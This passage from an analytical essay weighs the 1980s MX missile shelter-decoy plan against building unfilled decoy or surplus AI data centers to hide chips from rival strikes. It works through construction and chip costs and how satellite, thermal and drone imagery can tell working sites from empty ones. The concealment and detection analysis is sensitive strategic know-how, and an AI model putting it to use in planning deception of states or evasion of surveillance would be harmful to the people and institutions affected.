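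Closing more land would have made the secret safer but weakened one of the main arguments for the plan, that it would take so little land out of public use. Medalia reports critics' argument that the Soviet Union would have had an advantage if both countries built shelters, because it could close off vast areas without worrying about public opinion. According to GAO, the Air Force ruled out land within 200 nautical miles of an international border when it chose a region, partly to make sensors harder to use. The Air Force also objected to western Texas and New Mexico partly because a larger population would make the missiles harder to hide.

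A company can fence its data center campus, but it usually cannot close the nearby roads, land or airspace. Sensors in those places would cost much less today than in 1981.

### What Congress's analysts concluded

GAO left the question of whether the masking would work to the Office of Technology Assessment, another agency that advised Congress, and reported only on the Air Force's progress on the design. The Air Force had set up a special program to develop and deploy the countermeasures and to test them for as long as the system lasted.

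In February 1981, more than a year after full-scale development began, the Air Force still had not decided how to eliminate the remaining differences in signature between a missile on its launcher and a simulator. GAO added that the launcher might need further changes to keep its location secret. Between May and October 1980, the planned weight of the empty transporter had also risen from 750,000 to 1.1 million pounds, and its length from 180 to 201 feet. The Air Force was asking Congress to pay for thousands of shelters before it had a finished way to hide what was in them, though these problems don't prove that the masking would have failed. GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense tell Congress how the Air Force would enforce secrecy and what new laws it would need.

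The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, published in September 1981, found five ways of basing the missile that appeared feasible and offered reasonable prospects of survival. The shelters were one of them, as The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* had reported in June. Missiles in shelters would survive only if the Soviet Union could not find them, so the agency evidently did not think hiding them was hopeless. But it warned that all five had serious risks, high cost, important uncertainties or significant drawbacks, and that none was likely to protect the MX much before the end of the decade.

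The Office of Technology Assessment left some of its technical analysis out of the public report for security reasons and planned a classified annex. The Air Force could not have published a convincing account of its countermeasures either, because Soviet engineers would have learned from it which differences to look for. Voters and most outside scientists largely had to trust that the masking worked. Any owner of hidden data centers would have the same trouble convincing its own public, or an ally helping to pay, that the money was well spent.

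### The case for trusting the simulators

Supporters of the shelters pointed out that the Soviet Union could not be certain it had broken the secret of where the missiles were. This was a good answer to the charge that the United States could never be certain the secret was safe. Even if Soviet leaders had a sensor that seemed to work, they would have to be sure enough of it to stake their country's survival on it before ordering an attack. If the sensor was wrong about even 20 of the 200 missiles, the United States could still have 200 warheads left to retaliate with.

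This is a strong argument about a surprise nuclear attack. It would be weaker if Soviet leaders could check their sensor against known missile positions, and the annual opening of the shelters' roof ports for treaty verification might have let them do this. The argument is weaker still for data centers. A state that sends drones to the wrong warehouse loses some drones and perhaps provokes retaliation, but it would not usually risk its own destruction. It could also check the results of the first strike and try again.

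Supporters also pointed to the Navy, which had a security program to keep its missile submarines hidden. According to Soule and Davison, the Air Force planned a similar program to study new detection methods and devise ways to defeat them. Medalia describes a team of experts who would try to find the missiles, using more information than the Soviet Union was likely to have. When the team succeeded, the Air Force would fix the weakness the team had used.

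Such a team would have been a sensible precaution. If well-informed insiders could not find the missiles after years of trying, that would be fairly good evidence that Soviet agents could not either. It would still have been less reassuring than the Navy's evidence. An MX would stay for months in one of 23 known places, all of which someone with an instrument could walk up to, whereas a rival that finds a submarine has to keep following it as it moves around the ocean. The Navy was also testing its secrecy with real submarines on patrol, while the Air Force had no shelters in which to begin testing.

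Doubts about secrecy could have led to further spending. According to Medalia, critics feared that the United States would lose confidence in the masking and add antimissile weapons, undermining the Antiballistic Missile Treaty. The Army was studying a mobile radar and interceptor unit for each cluster. In *Modernizing Strategic Nuclear Forces*, written in 1986, Zwart (2012) explains that the Army would have hidden these units among the shelters too. The Air Force would then have had a second kind of object to disguise.

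### The Townes panel and the cancellation

The shelters lost political support before anyone had settled whether the masking would work. Ronald Reagan criticized them during the 1980 election campaign, apparently because of their social and environmental effects, cost and complexity. In March 1981 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appointed a panel to review options for basing the MX. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* treats the appointment as evidence that the administration was already unsure about the shelters.

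Charles Townes, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, led the fifteen-member panel. Besides the shelters, it studied antimissile defenses, deep underground bases and aircraft that would launch the missile in flight. These alternatives also had serious problems. Nobody had worked out how to fire a missile from a base deep enough to survive an attack. Aircraft waiting on runways might have only fifteen minutes to escape missiles from Soviet submarines. The panel suggested a new plane that could stay in the air for long periods, but buying and operating 75 of them for ten years would cost $80 billion to $100 billion, according to an estimate cited by Zwart. The panel did agree that the country needed a new land-based missile that could destroy hardened targets.

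Ranchers, miners, environmentalists, Native Americans and the Mormon Church had united against the plan in Nevada and Utah, and the region's Republican senators pressed Reagan to reconsider. Two of them, Jake Garn of Utah and Paul Laxalt of Nevada, published a report in June 1981 that questioned the Air Force's ability to keep the missiles hidden. Both had obvious local reasons to oppose the plan, but Barasch's worry about the longer term shows that the doubt was not just politically convenient.

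When Reagan cancelled the shelters on 2 October, he said the Soviet Union could overcome any number of them. That reason would have applied even if every simulator had worked perfectly. The Office of Technology Assessment had estimated that, without treaty limits, the Soviet Union could have 7,000 warheads to use against the shelters in 1990 and 12,000 in 1995. To save 100 missiles, the United States would need 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters by 1990 and 550 in 12,500 by 1995. It would have to decide on the larger system years in advance. If it built 4,600 shelters first and then found they were too few, the missiles might remain vulnerable into the mid-1990s.

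Cost was another reason for doubt, and government agencies had disagreed about it. Zwart recounts that under Carter the Department of Defense expected the system to cost $23 billion, while the White House budget office thought $40 billion was more realistic. They settled on $33 billion, which one historian describes as splitting the difference. By early 1981, according to GAO, the Air Force estimated that building the system and operating it until 2000 would cost about $34 billion in 1978 dollars, or roughly $70 billion including inflation.

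Secrecy was probably at most a secondary cause of the cancellation. Garn and Laxalt had raised doubts about it, but those doubts do not appear in Reagan's main public argument or in Medalia's summary of his campaign objections. A loss of secrecy would, however, have increased the number of shelters needed. Each empty shelter that the Soviet Union could rule out would have freed a warhead for another shelter. Ruling out 1,150 shelters would have cancelled the benefit of a year of construction at the planned rate. The United States would have had to guess both how many warheads the Soviet Union would build and how many shelters the Soviet Union could rule out.

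The government never built any of the shelters, so location uncertainty lost support without ever being tested in service. The doubts about masking were reasonable, but they were predictions. No Soviet satellite or agent had to pick out a real missile from among 22 simulators, and no American team spent years trying to do the same.

In the same announcement that ended the shelters, Reagan ordered 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos as a temporary measure, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1982* (1988). Research continued on antimissile defense and two other options, and the government was to choose a more durable solution in 1984. In 1986, when the first MX missiles were about to enter service, the program had shrunk to 50 missiles, all in the kind of silo whose vulnerability had prompted the shelter design.

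## What an unfilled data center would cost

By CBO's figures, an MX missile, including its support equipment and a share of the development cost, cost about fourteen times as much as a shelter. That is why the Air Force could plan 22 empty shelters for every full one. An empty data center costs much more relative to its contents, because the building itself contains so much expensive machinery. At late 2026 prices, a powered shell costs nearly half as much as the chips that would fill it.

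### What a megawatt costs

The research institute Epoch AI estimates the size and cost of large AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* gives a capital cost of $38 million per megawatt of IT load, of which $26 million is for servers and their network. The other $12 million is for land, the building with its power and cooling equipment, and utility works such as substations. A year earlier, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a total of $44 million, including $30 million for IT hardware, so the hardware's share of the cost has hardly changed.

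The property company JLL gives a similar price for the building. Its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* forecasts an average construction cost of $11.3 million per megawatt for 2026, up from $7.7 million in 2020 and $10.7 million in 2025. JLL calls this the "shell and core" cost, but it is far too high for a bare building and evidently includes the power and cooling plant. According to JLL's *2026 average data center construction costs in the largest global markets* (2025), the figure is for an air-cooled, 50-megawatt data center with one tenant, and excludes land and IT equipment. Liquid cooling, which the densest AI racks need, adds 10 percent, for a total of about $12.4 million per megawatt. The tenant may then spend up to $25 million per megawatt on AI hardware.

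The brokerage Bernstein attributes more of the cost to the building than Epoch AI does. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com summary of Bernstein's analysis, gives a total of $35 million per megawatt. Bernstein's prices for a single rack imply that about $20 million of this goes to computing hardware and $15 million to physical infrastructure. This total is probably higher than Epoch AI's, even though the stated figure is lower, because the two seem to count megawatts differently. Bernstein's electricity bill for a one-gigawatt site makes sense only if the gigawatt includes power for cooling and losses. Counted that way, Epoch AI's total would be about $30 million per megawatt.

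*Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an anonymous compilation of industry figures, gives the percentage of construction cost that goes to each part. The percentages are rough and do not add up to exactly 100. The first four rows below come from applying them to Epoch AI's $12 million.

| Part of the data center | Cost per megawatt of IT load |
|---|---|
| Building and land | $2.0–2.5 million |
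| Power supply | $4.8–5.4 million |
| Cooling | $2.4 million |
| Interior fit-out and other work | $2.4–3.0 million |
| Chips, servers and network | $26 million |

Bernstein gives a similar figure for power, about $5.3 million, made up of $2.1 million for generators and turbines, $1.8 million for transformers, and $1.4 million for the batteries that carry the load until the generators start. Its figure for cooling is lower, at $1.4 million. On either estimate, the walls and roof are a small part of a data center's cost.

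Bernstein attributes 39 percent of a data center's total cost to AI chips, 13 percent to the network, 3 percent to ordinary processors and just over 1 percent to storage. Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29 percent of the total, nearly the share Epoch AI gives to the entire powered shell. Chip prices could therefore fall a long way even if chips cost the same to make, which would make hiding them more expensive relative to their price.

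### Four grades of imitation

A state can leave a rival unsure what is inside a data center without building a complete one. The table shows the cost of four kinds of imitation for a site with an IT load of 100 megawatts. A filled site of that size costs $3.8 billion.

| Grade | Cost to build | Share of a filled site | Kind of site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty building | $240–300 million | 6–8% | Decoy |
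| Empty building with dummy cooling units | $290–350 million | 8–9% | Decoy |
| Working powered shell | $1.2 billion | 32% | Surplus |
| Powered shell that burns electricity to look busy | $1.2 billion, plus about $59 million a year | 32%, plus electricity | Surplus |

The price of the empty building is based on what Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data center landlords, spends on a shell. It typically spends 20 to 25 percent of the final construction cost before preparing the building for a tenant, according to the property news outlet The Real Deal (2025).

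The price of dummy cooling units is a guess, based on a metal box with a fan costing a fifth as much as a working chiller. Cooling units alone might not be enough, since Epoch AI's analysts recognize AI data centers by a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Imitation generators and transformers, also at a fifth of the real price, would add about $80 million. The decoy would still cost about a third as much as a powered shell.

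Spending $1.2 billion instead of $350 million would produce a site where chips could be installed. Whether that site would also fool a rival better than a decoy depends on which signatures the rival can detect.

The most elaborate imitation would draw power as though chips were running, probably through load banks, the heaters engineers use to test new data centers. A constant load of 100 megawatts uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year. That would cost about $53 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, but American data centers generally pay more. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center uses $83.40, an average of 2024 industrial prices weighted by where data centers are, which would raise the bill to $73 million. Bernstein assumes $150, which would raise it to $131 million.

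A good imitation would match the power use of a real data center, which does not run at full capacity all year. Epoch AI assumes in its model that the computing equipment uses 71 percent of its capacity on average, and that cooling and losses add 14 percent to its consumption. An imitation with the same pattern would use about 710 gigawatt-hours and cost $59 million a year. Over ten years, the electricity would cost half as much as the shell, not counting the heaters. An owner might recover some of this cost by replacing the heaters with bitcoin miners, which also produce heat but earn income.

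The cost is tolerable for one site, but twenty such sites would cost $1.2 billion a year and draw an average of 1.6 gigawatts. That is more than the 1.037-gigawatt IT load of Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of. An AI company that could get an extra 1.6 gigawatts would almost certainly rather use it to run chips.

### What each copy adds to the total

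The cost of hiding can be worked out from two prices. Suppose that a powered shell costs c and the chips to fill it cost r times as much. A filled site then costs c + rc, or c(1 + r), and an unfilled copy costs c. Each unfilled copy per filled site therefore adds this fraction to the total:

c ÷ c(1 + r) = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

An unfilled data center costs 1/(1 + r) as much as a filled one, where r is the cost of the contents divided by the cost of the shell. With k unfilled copies for every filled site, the total cost is 1 + k/(1 + r) times the cost of the filled sites alone.

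At Epoch AI's current prices, c is $12 million per megawatt and chips cost $26 million per megawatt, so r is about 2.2 and each unfilled copy adds 32 percent to the cost of a filled site. Ten filled sites of 100 megawatts each would cost $38 billion. Twenty unfilled copies would add $24 billion, raising the total by 63 percent to $62 billion for the same amount of computing. The owner could instead build six more filled sites with the $24 billion.

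The 96 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined IT load of 15.1 gigawatts, so one unfilled copy of each would cost about $180 billion. That is about a quarter of the more than $700 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect to spend on capital investment in 2026, mostly on data centers (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

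The result is sensitive to the price of chips.

| Prices | Shell, per megawatt | Chips and network, per megawatt | r | Added by each unfilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, current | $12 million | $26 million | 2.2 | 32% |
| The same, with chips at half the price | $12 million | $13 million | 1.1 | 48% |
| The same, with chips at twice the price | $12 million | $52 million | 4.3 | 19% |
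| JLL, 2026, with liquid cooling | $12.4 million | $25 million | 2.0 | 33% |
| Bernstein, late 2025 | $14.8 million | $20.2 million | 1.4 | 42% |

When chips become more expensive, an unfilled copy costs the same but becomes cheaper relative to the data center it protects. Nvidia told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was anticipating more expensive generations of chips. If capacity did come to cost that much and the shell stayed at $12 billion per gigawatt, an unfilled copy would add only 20 to 24 percent to the cost of the data center.

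Cheaper chips make an unfilled data center more expensive relative to a filled one. Bernstein estimates that racks built around custom chips, like those Google and Amazon design, reduce the total cost by about 19 percent. Almost all of the saving is in hardware, so an unfilled copy would add 52 percent to the total at Bernstein's prices. A company that makes its own chips would therefore have less reason to pay for extra buildings to hide them in.

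Recent trends make copies more expensive. The price of AI chips per watt has been almost flat, according to Epoch AI, while JLL finds that construction costs have risen 7 percent a year. If both trends continued for five years, r would fall from 2.2 to about 1.5 and each copy would add 39 percent to the cost.

Purchase prices also don't reflect that a building stays useful for much longer than the chips inside it, which the owner has to replace every few years. Epoch AI's model converts prices into yearly costs by charging 24 percent of the purchase price each year for servers and networks and 13 percent for facilities. A megawatt of chips then costs $6.2 million a year and its powered shell $1.6 million, so a copy adds 20 percent to yearly costs, compared with 32 percent by purchase price. The 20 percent figure is the better guide for a state that expects to hide its chips for decades, and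 the 32 percent figure for one that fears a war within two years and has to find the money now.

China could build copies more cheaply. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that, without hardware, a 400-megawatt data center costs about $2.4 billion to build in China ($6 million per megawatt) and $4 billion in the United States ($10 million per megawatt). It is uncertain whether Chinese chips cost as much per megawatt as Epoch AI's figure, but if they do, each unfilled copy would add about 19 percent to the cost.

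Even that is far above the figure for MX, where an empty shelter cost about 7 percent as much as a full one at CBO's prices. The figure was that low because the canister's expensive support equipment moved with the missile. If the Air Force had put a set in every shelter, it would have been 18 percent. In a data center the support equipment is the shell, so every surplus site needs its own. Shells on one campus could save some money by sharing a substation, but a single strike on the substation would then disable all of them.

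Under the MX plan, a shelter could also cost as little as a third as much as the warhead needed to destroy it. A surplus data center costs $1.2 billion, but the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites suggest that a few drones can disable one. Against such weapons, a cheap decoy has the advantage that its owner loses much less when an attacker hits it, which the formula does not count.

Spreading chips out may be a better use of the money than hiding them. Suppose a rival can destroy ten sites. If it picks at random among ten filled sites and twenty unfilled ones, it destroys a third of the chips on average. If the owner instead divided the same chips among thirty filled sites of 33 megawatts each, the rival would still destroy a third of them. But the owner would have paid about $38 billion instead of $62 billion, plus whatever it lost by building on a smaller scale, and would not have to keep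 secret which sites held chips. Unfilled copies therefore make most sense for an owner that needs its chips in a few large sites, for example to train a very large model, or that wants the extra buildings for some other reason.

### When buildings are scarcer than chips

These prices apply only if the owner can buy as many powered shells as it wants, and in 2026 it often cannot. JLL reports that the average wait for a grid connection in the main data center markets exceeds four years. *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters*, Zabelin's analysis for the data company PitchBook, estimates that builders can put up the shell of a large data center in 18 to 24 months, but that delays in connecting it stretch the whole project to between four and six years.

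Some companies move faster by generating their own power. Among the sites Epoch AI was tracking in late 2025, the time from starting construction to reaching one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Elon Musk's xAI expected to build its Colossus 2 data center in twelve months. But a private power station needs turbines, which are also in short supply. Twenty unfilled sites would need the same transformers, turbines, chillers and electricians as the owner's filled ones.

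An unfilled data center reduces the owner's computing capacity only if the owner has chips waiting for buildings, because chips that could have run there stay in a warehouse. If buildings are already waiting for chips, the owner loses only the money spent on the extra building.

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in, as Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reported. TechRadar quotes him as saying that his problem was not the supply of chips but that "I don’t have warm shells to plug into". Warm shells are also called powered shells.

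Two finished data centers stood empty in Santa Clara, California, because the city's utility could not supply either with enough electricity (Fortune, 2025). Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019, and the other was Stack Infrastructure's 48-megawatt project. According to GovTech, Digital Realty had installed no equipment, Stack did not expect power until 2027, and the utility would not finish its $450 million upgrade until 2028. The buildings belong to the cheapest grade of imitation, although their owners did not intend to deceive anyone. They would make poor decoys now because the press has reported that they are empty.

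By the spring of 2026 the shortage had shifted toward chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that power was the most common limit on AI growth in 2024 and 2025 but that chip production was becoming the tightest. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what it could produce. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. CNAS expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2026.

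Powered shells have not started to pile up, which suggests that chips are not the only limit. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that the property firm CBRE found vacancy in the main American data center markets had fallen to 1.4 percent of 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, or about 150 megawatts. A state that bought a single 100-megawatt surplus site in those markets would take two-thirds of that. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported in July that as much as half of the capacity planned for the year could arrive late.

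Microsoft now appears to be short of both chips and data center capacity. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that in July Microsoft was giving chips to its Copilot assistant ahead of its Azure cloud customers. In October its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply and that other companies had been late in delivering data center capacity to Microsoft.

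Some people believe that companies lack data centers for many more chips than they admit. Zitron, a persistent critic of AI spending, estimates in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that warehouses hold more than $200 billion worth. At Epoch AI's prices, those chips would fill nearly 8 gigawatts of data centers, or half the capacity of all 96 sites in its database. Zitron's estimate is hard to reconcile with CNAS's finding that customers pay more to rent an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023, than they did several years ago, because high rents give owners a strong reason to install unused chips. A Guardian investigation, which ServerNews summarized in August, found that Microsoft was running 2.2 million AI chips, half as many as experts had forecast. But Microsoft may never have received the rest.

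If shells really are the tighter limit, leaving one empty is very expensive. Stock Alarm's *What Is One Megawatt of AI Worth?* cites a rough estimate from the analyst Dylan Patel that a filled megawatt earns $10 million to $15 million a year in rent. After paying for the chips and electricity, the owner of a 100-megawatt site would have $300 million to $800 million a year left. An owner who has chips ready but leaves the site empty gives up that amount, which is two to five times the yearly cost of the shell itself.

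Surplus sites would probably be less of a burden for China than for the United States, because China seems to have cheap construction and too few good chips, so it would give up little computing by leaving a building empty. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the AI data centers China had rushed to build were largely unused, but most of these had chips and few customers, so they were not unfilled sites. A little over a year later, CNAS described China as severely short of chips. The two descriptions could both be accurate if the idle sites had the wrong chips or were too far from their users, or if demand has since caught up.

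The owner also has to commit years before it knows which shortage it will face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth". A state that ordered surplus sites in 2026, when chips were scarce, might receive them in 2030 and find that its companies urgently wanted to fill them.

### Surplus sites as a reserve

An owner who later fills a surplus site has only built it early, so the site is not really an extra expense. JLL expects the world to add nearly 100 gigawatts of data center capacity between 2026 and 2030, so most shells that a large AI power builds now will eventually be used. Keeping a 100-megawatt powered shell empty costs about $160 million a year on Epoch AI's assumptions. If construction prices rise by 6 percent in 2026, as JLL forecasts, building a year early might save about $70 million of that. Twenty sites that each stood empty for two years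 would then cost between $3 billion and $6 billion, instead of the $24 billion in the example above.

This is the best economic argument for surplus sites, but a site stops working as a decoy once it is filled. To keep twenty sites unfilled, the owner would have to finish a new one whenever it filled an old one, and leave the twenty empty even when chips were plentiful and customers were waiting. A private company would find that hard without a subsidy. A government could pay for the delay, perhaps about $160 million per site each year, but if shells were scarce it would have to match the much larger income the company was giving up.

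Surplus sites might also help a state recover from an attack. Zabelin notes that replacing high-voltage transformers and specialized cooling equipment can take months, even if the servers are undamaged. The chips in a 100-megawatt site cost about $620 million a year, so each month they sit idle wastes about $50 million. If the owner could move them to a surplus site and restart them three months sooner than it could repair the damaged one, it would save roughly what the surplus site costs to keep for a year.

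Decoys offer almost none of this. An owner could eventually turn an empty building into a data center, but in many places getting a grid connection would take years, and that is the step that cannot be sped up after an attack.

A surplus site is much less useful if the attack destroys the chips. TSMC has sold all the capacity of its most advanced production process through 2028, and CNAS reports that buyers often cannot get extra chips or memory at any price. A state with twenty intact shells and no chips would have to wait for new chips along with other buyers. To be sure of a quick recovery, it would also need to store spare chips. Enough chips for a single 100-megawatt site would cost $2.6 billion and lose much of their value within a few years.

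## Heat and electricity as signs of a working site

Surplus data centers protect the ones filled with chips only while a rival cannot tell them apart, and energy use is the hardest difference to hide. A filled site must shed as much heat as its chips draw in power, while an empty one draws very little power and stays close to the surrounding air temperature.

A rival can also check power measurements against heat measurements, because a data center cannot store heat for long. One day's heat from 100 megawatts of chips would warm about 200,000 cubic meters of water, or 80 Olympic swimming pools, by 10 degrees Celsius. Over any period longer than a few hours, the electricity going in and the heat coming out have to match, so a rival that measures one knows the other. A state that falsifies its electricity records also has to make the heat match them.

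### From the substation to the cooling plant

Grid electricity enters a data center through a substation, where the transformers typically lose somewhat less than one percent of it as heat. At 100 megawatts that is several hundred kilowatts, enough to make the transformers stand out to an infrared camera. A transformer that is connected but supplies nothing still loses a little power as heat, so it may look slightly warm.

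A site that generates its own electricity gives off much more heat. A gas turbine running on its own turns roughly a third to two-fifths of its fuel's energy into electricity. Generating 100 megawatts therefore sends another 150 to 200 megawatts of heat up the exhaust stacks, more than the chips produce.

The next stage is hidden inside the building. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, then passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Ordinary data centers can often use large fans and air conditioners, but air absorbs heat too poorly to cool racks as dense as those used for AI.

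The heat becomes detectable again when it is released outdoors. An air-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, with fans that pull outside air over its hot coils. If that air warms by 10 degrees Celsius, the fans of a 100-megawatt site have to move about 8,000 cubic meters of air a second. A water-cooled chiller instead sends its heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates, and a site of the same size would use about a million gallons a day. Both systems need large equipment that is open to the air.

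### What ordinary satellite images show

Epoch AI estimates how much computing a site can support by counting its cooling equipment from above. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the group often has little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a good way to estimate it.

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit, then counts the units and their fans and measures the fans' diameter. Epoch AI has used the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat a unit of each type and size can remove. The analyst multiplies that figure by the number of units to get the site's total cooling capacity. Some of that capacity is for heat from lighting and power supplies, so the analyst divides by an overhead factor to get the IT load. Finally, the analyst estimates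 the number of chips from the power each one needs and what is known about which chips the owner has bought.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 megawatts by the industry's standard formula.

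Epoch AI's estimates of cooling capacity were nearly perfect in the two cases where it could learn the true figure. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how hard the owner runs the equipment, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It expects its figures for IT load to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. When its analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The method also does not work on Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

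The method measures capacity, which is the important weakness for a state that wants to hide its chips. It assumes that nobody buys 100 megawatts of cooling without 100 megawatts of computers to cool. This is reasonable for a company trying to make money, but false for a surplus site. Without other evidence, a powered shell built as protection would go into the database as a data center full of chips.

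The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests what an outside analyst can learn from satellite images of two sites. The first is a data center with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, which the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed a site outline and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and part of the foundation at the eastern end was still exposed in late August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 but later gave December 2026 for the end of the initial phase.

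The second site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which was already running. The analyst found three substations there. The local utility had published a capacity of 8 megawatts for one and 150 for another. The third was about as big as the second, so the analyst estimated its capacity at 150 as well. The total was close to the one in the utility's announcements. Estimates based on cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300.

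Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at the same site, a number xAI had not publicized. The company had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines. xAI began removing the extra ones after residents complained, and a satellite image from that October shows 12.

The Federation of American Scientists found that ordinary imagery is generally better for tracking construction than for tracking activity. An image shows how many fans a cooling tower has but not how fast they turn. Parked cars show that somebody is at work, but they could belong to guards and electricians at an empty site. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may reveal where the owner plans to put the racks, but a surplus site would have the same floor plan.

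In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that picks out data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that it found every data center in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the dividing line to cooling equipment. Cooling towers are usually economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 200,000 square feet have one, so a small building with a row of them is conspicuous. A 1-megawatt data center uses the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a shipping container. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence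 agencies may be better at detecting data centers.

Clymer's classifier distinguishes data centers from other buildings but doesn't distinguish filled data centers from unfilled ones, so labeling a surplus site as a data center would be correct. In ordinary images, a powered shell looks identical to the site it imitates because it has the same substation, generators and chillers.

### What thermal images add

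A thermal camera records infrared light, which warmer surfaces give off more strongly, so it can show whether a chiller is running as well as whether it is there. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider infrared satellites a feasible way to detect data centers in use. They suggest that a working site may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips and cooling run continuously.

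The sharpest commercial thermal images come from the British company SatVu. In December 2025 it released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters wide, roughly the width of a large chiller. According to SatVu (2025), the image shows which chillers, transformers and substations are under load and which parts of the site are dormant.

SatVu sells such images, and its announcement includes no operating records from the mine to check this reading against. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* adds that the picture was probably two years old, because the satellite that took it, HotSat-1, had failed in December 2023. Rockdale has a mine that consumes 700 megawatts, and if that is the one in the picture, the test was easy. Still, the basic claim is plausible, since equipment shedding tens of megawatts should look different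 from equipment that is switched off.

SatVu launched a replacement satellite, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026, after more than two years without a working one. In May it released images of oil and gas plants in Cuba, India and Australia. *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*, published by Developments Today, reports the company's claim that one image shows an Indian refinery running below its normal capacity. If that reading is correct, the satellite can distinguish a plant running below capacity from one running normally, which would help a rival rank data centers by how much is running inside.

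HotSat-2 can take pictures by day and night. It does not record the pair of longer wavelengths that other satellites use to measure exact sea temperatures (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). This seriously limits a search for a slightly warm patch of ocean, but it matters less at a data center on land, where an analyst can compare one row of chillers with the next.

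Public satellites are much less useful for this. The American Landsat program measures surface temperatures at 100 meters per pixel every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a paper on simulating heat in cities. One of those pixels covers as much ground as 800 of SatVu's, so it blends the chillers with the roof, the parking lot and the grass. The whole Ajman site would fill about ten pixels. Clouds also block the view. Where the sky is overcast half the time, one such satellite would provide about one usable image a month. A single satellite like HotSat-2 cannot watch a site continuously either, although a state could buy or build several.

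Sunlight also makes thermal images harder to interpret. Spread over a site the size of Ajman, 100 megawatts of waste heat is about 1,000 watts per square meter, close to what the midday summer sun delivers. Sunlit roofs and asphalt can become very hot with no computers underneath, so night images should be clearer. The type of cooling also matters, because evaporation carries heat away as water vapor without warming surfaces much. A cooling tower may therefore look cooler than a row of air-cooled chillers removing the same amount of heat. Amazon's buildings without visible fans would presumably be harder to assess, because their heat leaves through less obvious openings.

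The closest thing to a published test on an unfilled building is a thermal drone flight over Vineland, New Jersey. The energy data company SynMax made the flight on 9 March 2026, over a campus that the cloud company Nebius was building. The first 50-megawatt building looked finished, with cooling units across the roof, and an industry database listed it as operational since October. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the cooling units were all cold and concludes that the building was not running.

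An analyst counting chillers would have estimated that the building held 50 megawatts of computing, and a single flight corrected that estimate by finding the cooling plant completely cold. SynMax sells these flights and published no confirmation from Nebius, but a cold cooling plant is hard to explain if 50 megawatts of chips are running. The test shows only whether computers are running, so a cold building may still contain chips that nobody has switched on.

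Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can deny a rival's drones access to its airspace, whereas satellites need no permission to pass overhead. That protection is less reliable in wartime, when drones have reached data centers in the Gulf and Russia.

### Whether data centers warm the land around them

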